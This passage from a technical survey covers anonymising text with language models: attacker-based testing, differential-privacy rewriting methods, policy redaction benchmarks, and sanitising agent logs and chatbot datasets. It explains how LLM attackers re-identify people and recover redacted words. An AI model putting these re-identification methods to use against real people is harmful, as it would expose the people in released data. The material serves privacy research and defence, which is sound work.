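For n = 53 this gives 0.055. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 5.5%, but not one of 4%. (The 6.7% given earlier for the same result is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which puts 0.025 in place of 0.05. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) recommends that stricter version whenever a test finds no failures.)

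| Texts attacked without success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*SurrogateShield* (2026) is an example of the second row. It describes a tool that replaces personal details with invented ones before a message goes to a chatbot. In a trial of 100 queries, a Claude model told to recover the original details recovered none. If the queries count as independent, the same attack could still succeed on up to 3% of similar queries. A company handling 100,000 such messages might therefore expose up to 3,000 of them despite the trial's result.

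The calculation assumes that the tested texts are a fair sample of the ones to be released and that the attacker stays the same. The second assumption fails in the AURA test. GPT-5.4 mini named at least six of the 53 speakers (11%) from the same texts on which Gemini had named none, twice the upper limit suggested by Gemini's result. Gemini also did worse than GPT-5.1 on text that DP-MLM had garbled, though it can search well. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* therefore describes such scores as results for one method against one attacker, not as guarantees. Testing more texts reduces the statistical error, but finding what one attacker missed requires testing with a different one.

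### Shared blind spots

In the adversarial loop, the attacker is supposed to catch what the redactor misses, but this works less well when one model plays both roles. If the model doesn't know that a haar is a sea fog, it won't remove the word when redacting or infer anything from it when attacking, so the loop will end with the clue still in the text.

Suppose a redactor and an attacker each detect nine clues in ten. If their gaps are unrelated, both will miss 1% of the clues (0.1 × 0.1). If their gaps are identical, both will miss 10%. Two models from different companies probably fall in between, because they have trained on much of the same web text. Staab and colleagues saw a mild case of shared gaps when GPT-4 graded the loop it had run.

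The list of traits to protect can have the same gaps as the attacker. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, GPT-4o-mini labelled the patients' traits in MedQA and was also the main attacker. A trait it can't detect would be missing from the list, so no score would fall if the text revealed it. Human labels help, as do facts that people supply about themselves, which Ko and colleagues and AgentDoxx used. Using a model from another family for the final attack is cheaper, and it doesn't expose the text to anyone else if the data holder runs an open model on its own machines.

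### Attackers that arrive later

Even if the model used to test a redaction had no blind spots today, the result would be weak evidence about attackers in five years. Ochs and Habernal compare redaction with cryptography, where designers plan for the computers that attackers may have in the future and have already prepared for quantum machines. Data protection law has no equivalent calculation. Under the GDPR, the data holder should consider the technology available at the time and its likely development, but the regulation gives no figure for how strong an attacker to assume.

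Once other people have copied a text, nobody can fix its flaws with an update, as a software company can for its product. The AOL search histories had been public for two decades when Ko and colleagues attacked them.

This also makes research on attacks awkward. The ethics board that turned down Ochs and Habernal worried that a working attack would expose people in texts already published, whom nobody could protect afterwards. Ochs and Habernal accept that risk but argue for publishing anyway, as cryptographers do when they break a cipher, because otherwise data holders will keep releasing texts with the same weakness.

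## Would a mathematical privacy guarantee do better?

An attack test measures only how well particular attackers did. *Differential privacy* limits what any attacker can learn, by making the redactor's choices partly random. For example, suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever had a seizure, and each person privately flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have had a seizure say "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else says it 25% of the time. A "yes" is only three times as likely from one group as from the other, so it is only weak evidence that the person who gave it has had a seizure. The researcher can still estimate how common seizures are, because the share of random answers is known.

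### What epsilon means

For text, the redactor M takes the place of the coin. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two input texts x and x′ and any output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z].

The inequality means that no output may be more than e^ε times as likely from one original as from another. In the survey the ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. Some systems add a small δ to the right-hand side, which allows small violations of the limit.

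If an attacker thinks two possible originals are equally likely, one containing "seizure" and the other "migraine", the rewritten text can shift those odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

| ε | Largest probability ratio | Highest confidence the attacker can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The guarantee keeps an attacker in real doubt at ε = 1 but allows near certainty at ε = 10, although an attacker may not reach it.

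The limit holds whatever the attacker does with the text afterwards. Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture slides, lists this property as resilience to post-processing. Searching the web or running a model from 2035 is just further computation on z, and it can't add information about the original that z doesn't contain. This is what the adversarial loop lacks. The limit does not cover the original file, though. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. (A final version by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) has replaced the draft.)

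Near and Darais describe differential privacy mainly as a tool for analysing many people's data, where the result should be about the same whether or not one person takes part. Rewriting a single document is harder because the inequality covers *any* two texts, so the pharmacist's post about insulin must produce nearly the same range of outputs as a soup recipe. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that a small ε would then make the collected texts essentially useless.

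### How DP-MLM picks a word

Most systems therefore work on one word at a time. An older family of methods turns each word into a list of numbers, adds random noise, and outputs a word whose numbers are close to the result. These methods choose each replacement without using the rest of the sentence, so the output is less grammatical. Mattern and colleagues found that one of them replaced about one word in six with a word of a different part of speech at ε = 8.

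*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model that fills in blanks. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. The software puts a blank in place of one token and shows the model the sentence, with the original sentence alongside for context.
2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it fits the blank.
3. The software clips the scores to a fixed range of width Δ, so that no original can push a score beyond it.
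4. It divides each score u by a temperature T = 2Δ/ε and draws a token at random, with probability proportional to e^(u/T).
5. It moves on to the next token, keeping the replacements already made.

Step 4 adds the noise. Changing the original can alter any score by at most Δ, which changes its weight, e^(u/T), by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The weights are divided by their total to get probabilities, and that total can also change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). Each probability can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), which equals e^ε.

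In the team's example, "The cat sat on the mat" became "The kitten slept on the pillow" with the original alongside and "A boy sat across the bench" without it.

The same formula explains why strict settings produce gibberish. The best-scoring token can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst. At ε = 10 that is 148 times, but the model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so even a perfect fit has at most a 0.3% chance of being chosen. The maximum rises to about 84% at ε = 25 and is practically 100% by ε = 50.

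### From one token to a whole document

The guarantee weakens with each token drawn. The probability of an n-token text is the product of n probabilities, each of which can differ by a factor of up to e^ε between two originals, so the document-level limit is e^(nε). This rule is called *basic composition*. With 200 tokens at ε = 10 each, the document's ε is 2,000, and the permitted ratio is a number with 869 digits, which rules out practically nothing.

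To give those 200 tokens a document-level ε of 1, each would need an ε of 0.005. The best-fitting word would then be only 0.25% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so the output would be almost random words.

Some systems report a smaller ε by letting the permitted ratio grow with the distance between two texts, an approach called metric privacy. Mattern and colleagues object that this distance usually grows with text length, so the permitted ratio still does too, through the distance instead of ε.

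Protecting only certain words, rather than the whole document, can still expose a fact, because several words usually point to it. If Marta's clinic notes mention a seizure, a neurologist, an anticonvulsant and a driving ban, and a word-by-word method protects each at ε = 2, the four clues together can multiply the attacker's odds by up to e^8, or about 3,000. With DP-MLM, each replacement also depends on the whole original sentence. Changing one original word can therefore affect every replacement, so even a single word gets only the document-level limit.

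Meisenbacher and colleagues also leave common function words unchanged by default. Lists of these words usually include "he" and "her", so the output would still reveal Marta's sex at any ε. The output is the same length as the input, so the guarantee strictly covers only comparisons between texts of equal length, as Mattern and colleagues note of word-by-word methods generally. A variant of DP-MLM that adds and deletes words can double the total ε.

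The team tested how this affects utility and privacy in practice. For utility, they trained a classifier on rewritten film reviews to predict whether each was positive. For privacy, they trained another on rewritten Yelp reviews to predict which of ten people had written each one.

| ε per token | Document-level ε for 200 tokens | Film reviews classified correctly | Yelp authors identified (F1) |
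|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | none | 95.7% | 87.2 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 62.4 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 76.5% | 61.1 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 84.1% | 73.9 |
| 250 | 50,000 | 86.1% | 74.1 |

In the first row of rewritten text, at ε = 10, the output is close to gibberish, and a classifier judged the sentiment of Yelp reviews no better than if it had always guessed the more common answer. Yet the other classifier still identified the author far more often than the 10% expected by chance. This is probably because DP-MLM preserves function words, punctuation and word order, which are all markers of style. Two rival methods that don't preserve sentence structure scored about 20 on author identification at the same setting, but their output shared almost no words with the original.

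That attacker was trained on rewritten texts. One trained only on originals scored 13.7, which would have made the method look safe. Anyone can create rewritten training texts by running DP-MLM on a suspect's known writing, so the higher figure is the one to plan for.

### The same epsilon, very different protection

The composed figure is an upper limit, and real attackers may learn much less than it allows. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, measured the gap for six rewriting methods. They showed an attacker a rewritten sentence and two possible originals, and asked which was the real one. After 10,000 trials they converted the success rate into the ε it implied, from 0 if the attacker was guessing to a maximum of about 7.5 if the attacker was always right.

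Two methods that add noise to a numerical summary of the whole sentence scored close to 0, even when their official ε was 1,000 or more. Methods that work token by token scored much higher, partly because their official ε applies to each token. At an official ε of 1,000, one token-level method returned a near-verbatim copy of a sentence asking a company not to share the writer's name. One of the whole-sentence methods turned the same sentence into something like a newspaper's sign-up link.

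An ε of 1,000 can mean either no privacy or no usable text, so a buyer can't compare two products by that number. The low scores are also partly due to a malfunction. When the team attacked the noisy numerical summary directly, the attacker nearly always succeeded at the higher settings. This shows that the sentence was lost in the step that turns numbers back into words, not hidden by the noise. The test also can't register any value above 7.5, so it can't distinguish an ε of 8 from an ε of 2,000.

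### Recovering the replaced words

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, asked how well the best possible attacker could do against methods that randomly replace sensitive words. Their attacker knows the software's probabilities and has 1,000 sentences from a similar source. For each published word y, surrounded by the sanitized words c, it picks the original x with the highest value of

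Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) × Pr(c | x, y).

The three terms are how often the software replaces x with y, how common x is, and how well x fits the surrounding words. Suppose a sanitized note says "migraine". The software might replace "ague" with "migraine" 20% of the time and "seizure" with "migraine" 10% of the time. But if "seizure" is 50 times as common as "ague" in clinic notes, it is 25 times as likely to be the original word, before the attacker considers the context.

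On film reviews protected at ε = 4, the attack recovered 50.3% of the replaced words, nearly 1.5 times as many as the best earlier attack. The team estimated that no attacker could recover more than 52.5%. The software chose among sets of 20 words, so random guessing would recover about 5%.

The guarantee held throughout, even though the attack recovered half the hidden words at an ε that sounds modest to a specialist. With 20 equally likely originals, ε = 4 permits a success rate of up to 74%. The attack needs suitable example sentences. When Tong and colleagues had it learn from film reviews and then attack encyclopedia questions, it did only about as well as older methods.

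### Protecting only the marked passages

If covering every token is impractical, a system can apply the guarantee only to the sensitive ones. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) does this while a language model paraphrases a document. Someone first marks the names, dates and other sensitive passages. For each word it writes, the model makes two predictions, one with the marked passages visible and one with blanks in their place. The software blends the two, giving the first as much weight as it can while keeping the blend within a set distance of the second. The marked passages can therefore influence each word only slightly. If there are several types of passage, the software repeats this for each type and averages the results.

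The test used rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the personal details. The attacker knew the method, the model and the rest of the document, and had to pick the hidden details from five options. Perplexity measures how poorly the system predicts the words of the original document, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
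| Paraphrase with a request to protect privacy | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Delete marked passages, then paraphrase | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier token-level method, at its most readable | 4.26 | 56.7% |

DP-Prompt's ε at that setting is above 100,000. DP-Fusion's is much lower, between 16 and 66 for the whole output, but even e^16 is nearly nine million. That limit would still allow an attacker choosing among five options to be almost certain of the right one, so the reassurance comes from testing, in which the attacker succeeded 26–29% of the time.

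Deleting the marked passages did almost as well as DP-Fusion. When a model judged which version kept more information, it chose DP-Fusion over deletion 56% of the time at the loosest setting and 45% at the strictest. Thareja and colleagues expect DP-Fusion to have a larger advantage in documents with more sensitive passages, where deletion removes more, and saw signs of this in a set of medical texts.

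Deletion also shows that a guarantee about marked words doesn't cover what the surrounding words reveal. A deleted passage has no influence, so its ε is 0, but the attacker still beat the 20% expected from guessing, presumably by using the words around the gap. Unmarked details, such as the left shark, get no protection either. A data holder could have an attacker model with web search mark the passages, as AURA does, and pass them to DP-Fusion, but the guarantee would cover only what the attacker had found.

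### A test or a guarantee?

The argument for relying on tests instead of a mathematical guarantee is that the sanitized text remains useful. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* acknowledges that AURA has no formal guarantee. But in the same paper's tests of DP-MLM, which has one, against attackers that search, the settings that stopped nearly every attack left little for a researcher to use. Settings from ε = 70 upward were worse than AURA with fitted lists on both privacy and utility.

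Guarantees that cover a whole record have the same problem. Xin and colleagues also tested a method that trains a small model on all the records with added noise, then uses it to write new ones. It protected patients better than any other method they tried, but the exam-taking model scored lower with the synthetic notes than with no notes, and a judge rated the text 36% worse.

Supporters of formal methods can fairly answer that the worst case is far too pessimistic, and that settings that keep the text readable still defeat many attackers. But the evidence for this comes from attack tests with the same weaknesses as those used on the adversarial loop. Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge this for DP-MLM, claiming only that it protects privacy "empirically" and "by proxy". At any setting that leaves a document readable, the data holder relies on tests with or without a formal guarantee,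 and redactors without one have generally done better on them.

Formal methods still have one practical advantage. Because their probabilities are known, Tong and colleagues could work out roughly the best possible attack. Nobody can do that for a model following written instructions, and they excluded such redactors from their study as too complex.

A mathematical guarantee works better when the reader needs a statistic instead of the documents. One patient can change a count of how many notes mention seizures by at most one, so random noise that typically moves the count by one or two is enough for an ε of 1. An error that small hardly matters if the total is in the thousands. But a noisy count doesn't help a researcher who needs to read what the pharmacist wrote about the insulin shortages.

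## Can the same method hide secrets other than identity?

The redactors described so far hide who someone is. The same loop can hide a business plan, a password or a trade technique if the redactor and the attacker get a different list of things to look for. Take an invented email from a factory manager:

> Don't renew the Leeds lease. Once the auditors have been in March, the presses go to Gdansk, and Priya can tell the staff then.

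The secret, which is never stated outright in the email, is that the company will close its Leeds plant. Entity masking would hide Leeds, March, Gdansk and Priya, but a reader could still work out that the company is leaving a site and hasn't told the people who work there. Vaguer wording protected Marta by making her description fit more people, but that protection doesn't apply here because everyone knows which company sent the email.

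Hiding a company's secret is in one way easier than hiding a person's identity. A publisher can't list every detail that a stranger might look up to identify a writer, but a company knows what it wants to hide. It can write questions with known answers, such as "Which plant will close?", and ask the attacker those questions after each round. The score still needs a baseline, because an attacker that knows the company has three plants will guess the right one a third of the time. The test also covers only the questions that the company thought to ask.

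### Redacting under a written policy

People disagree about what to hide unless someone tells them. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 85 people with its own labels. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for items that are sensitive in any context, but with only 47.7% for items whose sensitivity depends on context. One of its examples is a quarterly financial report, which is harmless unless a heading forbids distribution.

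*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a test presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, therefore gives the redactor a written policy along with each text. Some of the 187 policies are narrow, such as keeping instructors' names confidential, while others cover all strategic business information. The 514 texts consist of 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays.

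1. A language model breaks each text into the smallest facts that a reader could infer from it, including unstated ones, and marks those that violate a policy. Two people correct its work. The whole set has 8,053 facts.
2. The redactor rewrites the text to comply with the policy.
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the result and decides which of the facts a reader could still infer.

The two scores are

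security = sensitive facts removed / all sensitive facts,

utility = other facts preserved / all other facts.

Suppose the Leeds email and its replies contain ten facts, four of them sensitive. If the redactor removes three of the four sensitive facts and two of the six harmless ones, security is 75% and utility is 67%.

Jeon and colleagues adapted the adversarial loop so that one model call lists what violates the policy and a second rewrites the text. They compared this version with masking across 11 models, four of which are in the table.

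| Model | Security: masking | Security: one round | Security: two rounds | Utility: masking | Utility: one round | Utility: two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

Masking removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. The loop removed more, but it also destroyed much more of the other information. Deleting facts at random, without reading the policy, would give security and utility scores that total about 100, because deleting 70% of everything gives 70 for security and 30 for utility. All 11 models, with all three methods, had totals between 116 and 128. When Jeon and colleagues redacted the texts by hand, their best total was 148 (62.8 for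 security and 85.2 for utility), so the models have a lot of room to improve.

Additional rounds mostly trade utility for security. With GPT-4.1-mini, a third round raised security by 15 points and lowered utility by 16. More rounds can make up for a smaller model, though. Seven rounds with GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than two with GPT-5, but a second round with the even smaller GPT-4.1-nano brought no improvement.

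One Enron email recommends a scheduler for an award because she worked seven days a week for about two months, often arriving before 4 a.m., in a year when a pipeline had exploded. A single round with GPT-4.1-mini turned this into praise for "the employee" and her dedication during "operational challenges". The second round only removed the sender's and recipient's first names, which the first round had left in.

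These scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5 judged the text from two rounds with GPT-4.1, security was 96.6% and utility was 18.6%. When GPT-4.1-nano judged the same text, they were 48.8% and 77.6%. Larger models seem to need clearer support in the text before they accept that a reader could infer a fact. A company that saw only the 96.6% might think that almost nothing had leaked, even though the same judge also missed about four in five of the harmless facts. The ranking of the three methods was the same under every judge.

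Jeon and colleagues also warn that a judge may have seen the source documents during training. The Enron and Clinton emails have been public for years, so a judge that has memorized one could mark a fact as still inferable after the redactor had removed it, making the redactor look worse than it is. They suggest testing on documents published after the judge's training ended. A company testing its own unpublished emails would avoid the problem.

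The judge is also a limited attacker. It receives each secret in advance and is told to use only the text, so its verdict is weak evidence of what a competitor could learn by comparing the Leeds email with job advertisements in Gdansk.

### Replacing a secret with a more general phrase

Employees also reveal secrets when they paste them into an outside chatbot. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026) describes a gateway that rewrites each message before it leaves the company. A language model follows a written codebook based on the GDPR and German trade secret law and tries four treatments in order.

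1. It deletes a sensitive detail that the request doesn't need.
2. It replaces a name or confidential detail with an invented one and uses the substitute consistently, so "Project Titan" becomes "Project Atlas".
3. It generalizes, so "University of Oxford" becomes "a leading UK university".
4. It redacts the detail if it estimates that fewer than five real people or organizations would still fit the description.

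Elsewhere in the paper, "Project Titan" becomes "a strategic internal initiative", which is a true description. The invented name does little harm here because the exchange is private and the gateway is designed to restore the real details in the chatbot's reply.

On 127 test messages, the gateway removed 89.9% of the trade secrets that a reader could recognize only from context, while Presidio removed 3.1%. For secrets that stand alone, such as a project code, the gateway removed 97.6% and Presidio removed 28.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting and helped check it, but a human expert also labelled every test message, and a second expert reviewed the disagreements.

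At least one of the successes is doubtful. An employee's message named a project "OnionAnatomy" and mentioned Tor and I2P, two networks for anonymous browsing. The gateway renamed the project "DarknetMediaAnalysis", which reveals more to an outsider than the code name did.

Human reviewers also compared the chatbot's answers before and after rewriting. The gateway badly damaged 18% of the answers and Presidio 22%. On messages packed with invented personal details and trade secrets, the gateway badly damaged 28% and Presidio 16%. One of these messages asked for help with an error code from a particular photo editor. The gateway replaced the editor's name with an invented one but kept the code. The code was meaningless without the product's real name, so the chatbot could give only generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that in such cases a message can't be both useful and private.

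The gateway has to run on the company's own machines, or the secrets leave the company anyway. The three small models the team tried on a home graphics card couldn't reliably find the implied details, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers, in place of a local model. Those small models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Rewriting took 14 seconds per message on average. For patient records and messages between lawyers and clients, where the law may not allow any leaks, Grötzner and Tippe recommend fixed rules that always delete sensitive details.

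### Records of AI agents at work

An AI agent that writes code or analyzes data leaves a record of its messages, commands and results. The agent's software sends this growing record, which often contains private file names and passwords, to the company that runs the model. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a program that rewrites the record on the user's machine before the software sends it.

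File paths get a consistent stand-in that keeps their structure. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes roughly `REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`, so the file type and legal folder remain visible to the model. A credential, such as a password or access key, becomes an invented one in the same format. When the model issues a command containing a stand-in, the program puts the real value back before the command runs.

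Xia and Park planted 852 invented credentials in 200 agent sessions, so they knew where each one was and could search the output for it. SlotGuard leaked none. Replacing credentials with labels such as API_KEY leaked 23.5%, exactly the 200 credentials that the records had exposed in separate pieces. SlotGuard caught these by tracking related values across the whole session.

SlotGuard had no leaks in 852 attempts. By the formula used for AURA's clean result, that puts its true leak rate below about 0.35%, but only for credentials like the ones its own developers planted. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) notes that this kind of test covers secrets that appear literally and does not measure what a reader could infer. It also rejects the common shortcut of checking a redactor's output with the detector that did the redacting, because the measured leak is then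 close to zero by construction.

SlotGuard's larger advantage is that the agent can still do its job. Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks.

| Share of tasks completed | Original record | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
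| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

An agent can't open a file whose path has been replaced with a blank. The team did not test an attacker that tries to infer the real values from the rest of the record, and it acknowledges that formats and context can still reveal information. The prototype also let through one unusual path, the standard location of an administrator's private key.

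A technique, such as a way of analyzing lake data or an attack in a red-team transcript, is harder to hide because the record shows it step by step. Companies often write their know-how into skill files, which specify the formulas, thresholds and tools an agent should use. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tests whether others can rebuild that know-how from published records, and how to prevent it. Its system, RedAct, works from the skill files.

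1. One model call lists the protected items in the files, and a person removes duplicates.
2. Another rewrites the agent's messages so that those items become general descriptions. It keeps the order of the steps, the evidence of which tools the agent used, and the final answer.
3. Software rejects the new version if its format is broken or the final answer has changed.

In one example, an agent works out why a lake is warming. The original record lists the statistical methods, including factor analysis. The rewritten record replaces these with a statement that the agent wrote and ran an analysis script, but keeps the result that heat accounts for 53% of the warming. It also keeps printed output headed "Loadings Matrix", which a statistician would recognize as the product of a factor analysis. RedAct rewrites what the agent wrote, but the results of the agent's commands can still reveal the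 method.

Xu and colleagues measured leakage on 75 long tasks by letting other agents learn from the records. Without help, those agents passed 68.0% of the checks along the way, and with the real skill files they passed 76.5%. With skills extracted from the original records, they passed 73.5%, so the records had transferred

(73.5 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) = 65%

of the files' value. Across three ways of reusing the records, the figure was 45–67%. After RedAct's rewriting it was below zero for all three, so the records had become slightly worse than no help.

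Much of this effect depends on giving the rewriter the list of protected items. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, extracted skills still transferred 52% of the value when the rewriter didn't have the list, compared with −37% when it did. Even with the list, 29% of the protected items remained in the records.

The rewritten records kept 91–97% of the final answers, tool names and other items that an automatic check would look for, but that may not satisfy a human auditor. Two people rated how useful 50 rewritten records were for auditing and gave them an average of 6.5 out of 10. A 7 meant that the core workflow was clear, and a 6 meant that a reader could roughly follow the agent but couldn't locate a specific error. An auditor of the lake record could confirm that an analysis took place, but would struggle to say whether the agent had chosen the right one.

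RedAct can also insert harmless habits into the records, such as checking the software version first. If a rival trains a model on these records, the model may pick up the habits. Small models trained this way showed the two most detectable habits in at least 94% of test runs, compared with at most 2% for models without this training.

### When exact rules beat a model

Credentials mostly have a fixed format, and a company can keep a list of its own, so software can search for the exact strings. Rules give the same answer every time and are fast. SlotGuard's rules take about 14 millionths of a second per agent turn, while its optional language model takes about three quarters of a second. If a key leaks, the company can cancel it, which it can't do with a business plan or a person's name.

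Rules miss credentials in unexpected places. Xia and Park describe a cloud access key that appeared inside a long command when an agent listed the programs running on a computer. A tool that looks for "api_key=" followed by a value would miss it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) finds that existing detectors don't cover credentials in plain-language instructions or printed output.

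Patterns also match things that aren't secret. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that a pattern search flagged 1,380 shared chatbot conversations, and that a trained classifier was needed to separate real keys from placeholders such as "insert_your_key". *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports that a detector built on language models found credentials more accurately than existing tools. So a model can help find credentials, but exact search is still worth running as a last check.

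Rules that search for patterns can't detect facts that only context implies, such as that `layoff_bob.pdf` is a sensitive file name or that an expiring lease means a closure. On 30 test file names, SlotGuard's rules found 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, though judging by the reported scores, about one in six flagged names was not sensitive.

A model that removes a secret may also reveal it when describing the edit. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) cites a user who asked a chatbot to take a password out of some code before sharing it. The chatbot removed the password, then added a comment that mentioned the removal and quoted the password. In controlled tests with six models, a reader who saw only the finished reply could recover the withdrawn item about 13% of the time. None of the recovered items were credentials, so the password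 case may be rare. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit cut recovery to 1.3% in conversations and 3.1% in agent tasks. The filter must be given the withdrawn items, which a publisher with a list of secrets already has.

Some data holders discard documents whose whole subject is confidential instead of trying to rewrite them. *TrajLong* (2026) describes cleaning records of agents doing real office and programming work for use as training data. Its developers treated keys, file paths and internal web domains as identifiers to replace, but discarded every record that involved internal documents or prominently named a company. Discarding records is easy when there are thousands to choose from, but it doesn't help a company that needs to publish a particular one.

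## How are user conversations with AI systems studied and released?

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and colleagues, so discarding every sensitive conversation would give researchers a distorted picture of how people use AI. A company or research group can either sanitize the conversations and publish them, or keep them private and publish only summaries of what large groups of users talked about.

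### Publishing the conversations themselves

Two well-known public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, hold about a million conversations each. WildChat's developers offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and recorded the chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Neither collection looks much like ordinary use of a commercial assistant. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that deliberately test what a model can or will do.

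*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection of almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and AI agents, gathered from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire.io that saves each session to a public branch of the repository. Before release, the team ran Presidio over every prompt and response to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, a step it took from WildChat's procedure. It then used TruffleHog, which searches for credentials, to remove passwords and access keys.

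This is entity masking, so it leaves the ordinary details that can single someone out. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reproduces some medical conversations from WildChat. In one, a 22-year-old describes losing control of one side of the body for about ten seconds at a time. Another still contains a child's first name, his age and the length of his fever. The paper also reports that several sensitive chats have since disappeared from WildChat, but anyone who downloaded the earlier version still has them.

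In SWE-chat, masking a developer's name hides very little, because each session links to a change in a public repository, where anyone can look up who made it. The developers chose to put their logs online, so the dataset exposes less private information than a collection of chatbot conversations would. But it also adds new information about them, because a language model rated the success of each session and sorted the users into types such as "vague requester" and "mind changer". About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, so a reader could probably attach some of those labels to the company's staff. The logs also contain 2 million actions by the agents, such as commands and file edits. Baumann and colleagues mention running Presidio on the prompts and responses, but not on these actions.

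### A better detector: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text and can run on a laptop. It labels every word in a single pass, using the words on both sides as context. It looks for eight kinds of information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is meant to cover details of private individuals and leave public ones alone.

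On a synthetic test set called PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it flagged was correct, for an F1 score of 96%. The score rises to 97.4% after corrections to the test set's labels, but the corrections covered only items that Privacy Filter had flagged and the test set had not. A reasoning model reviewed these items and removed about 10,000 of them from the count of errors. OpenAI tried the same review on items that Privacy Filter had missed, but dropped it because the reviewer agreed with humans only 85% of the time.

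Even if redaction removed 98% of personal details, a collection containing a million would keep about 20,000 of them, and that rate is lower on harder text. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports a test in which simple synthetic examples either named the type of detail ("my home landline number") or gave no clue to it.

| Share of details found | Clue before the detail | Clue after it | No clue |
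|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 86% | 71% | 58% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |

People often paste tables and notes into chatbots, and a number in them may have no label nearby. The model also has trouble when a user gives something a code name and reveals the number much later in the conversation.

Privacy Filter's F1 score was only 54.5% on an unfamiliar set of legal and medical questions. The score was low partly because the test set counted only the writer's own details as personal, so flagging other people's names was an error. But Privacy Filter also missed a fifth of the details that did count. Training it on 10% of the set raised the score to 96%, so data holders should label some examples for training if they can.

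None of the eight categories covers a job, an illness or an unusual event, such as the pharmacist's insulin shortages. OpenAI warns users not to treat the model as an anonymization tool and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

### Clio: publishing only summaries

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, keeps the conversations private. Suppose the pharmacist asks Claude to help her write a complaint about the shortages in Leeds. Clio processes her conversation along with many thousands of others, as follows.

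1. **Extract facets.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Each answer is a *facet*. Hers might be "asked for help writing a complaint about medicine shortages at a hospital".
2. **Cluster.** Software converts the facets into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
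3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. **Summarize.** A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster, and some from neighboring clusters for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to leave out private information. Her cluster might become "Draft complaints about health services".
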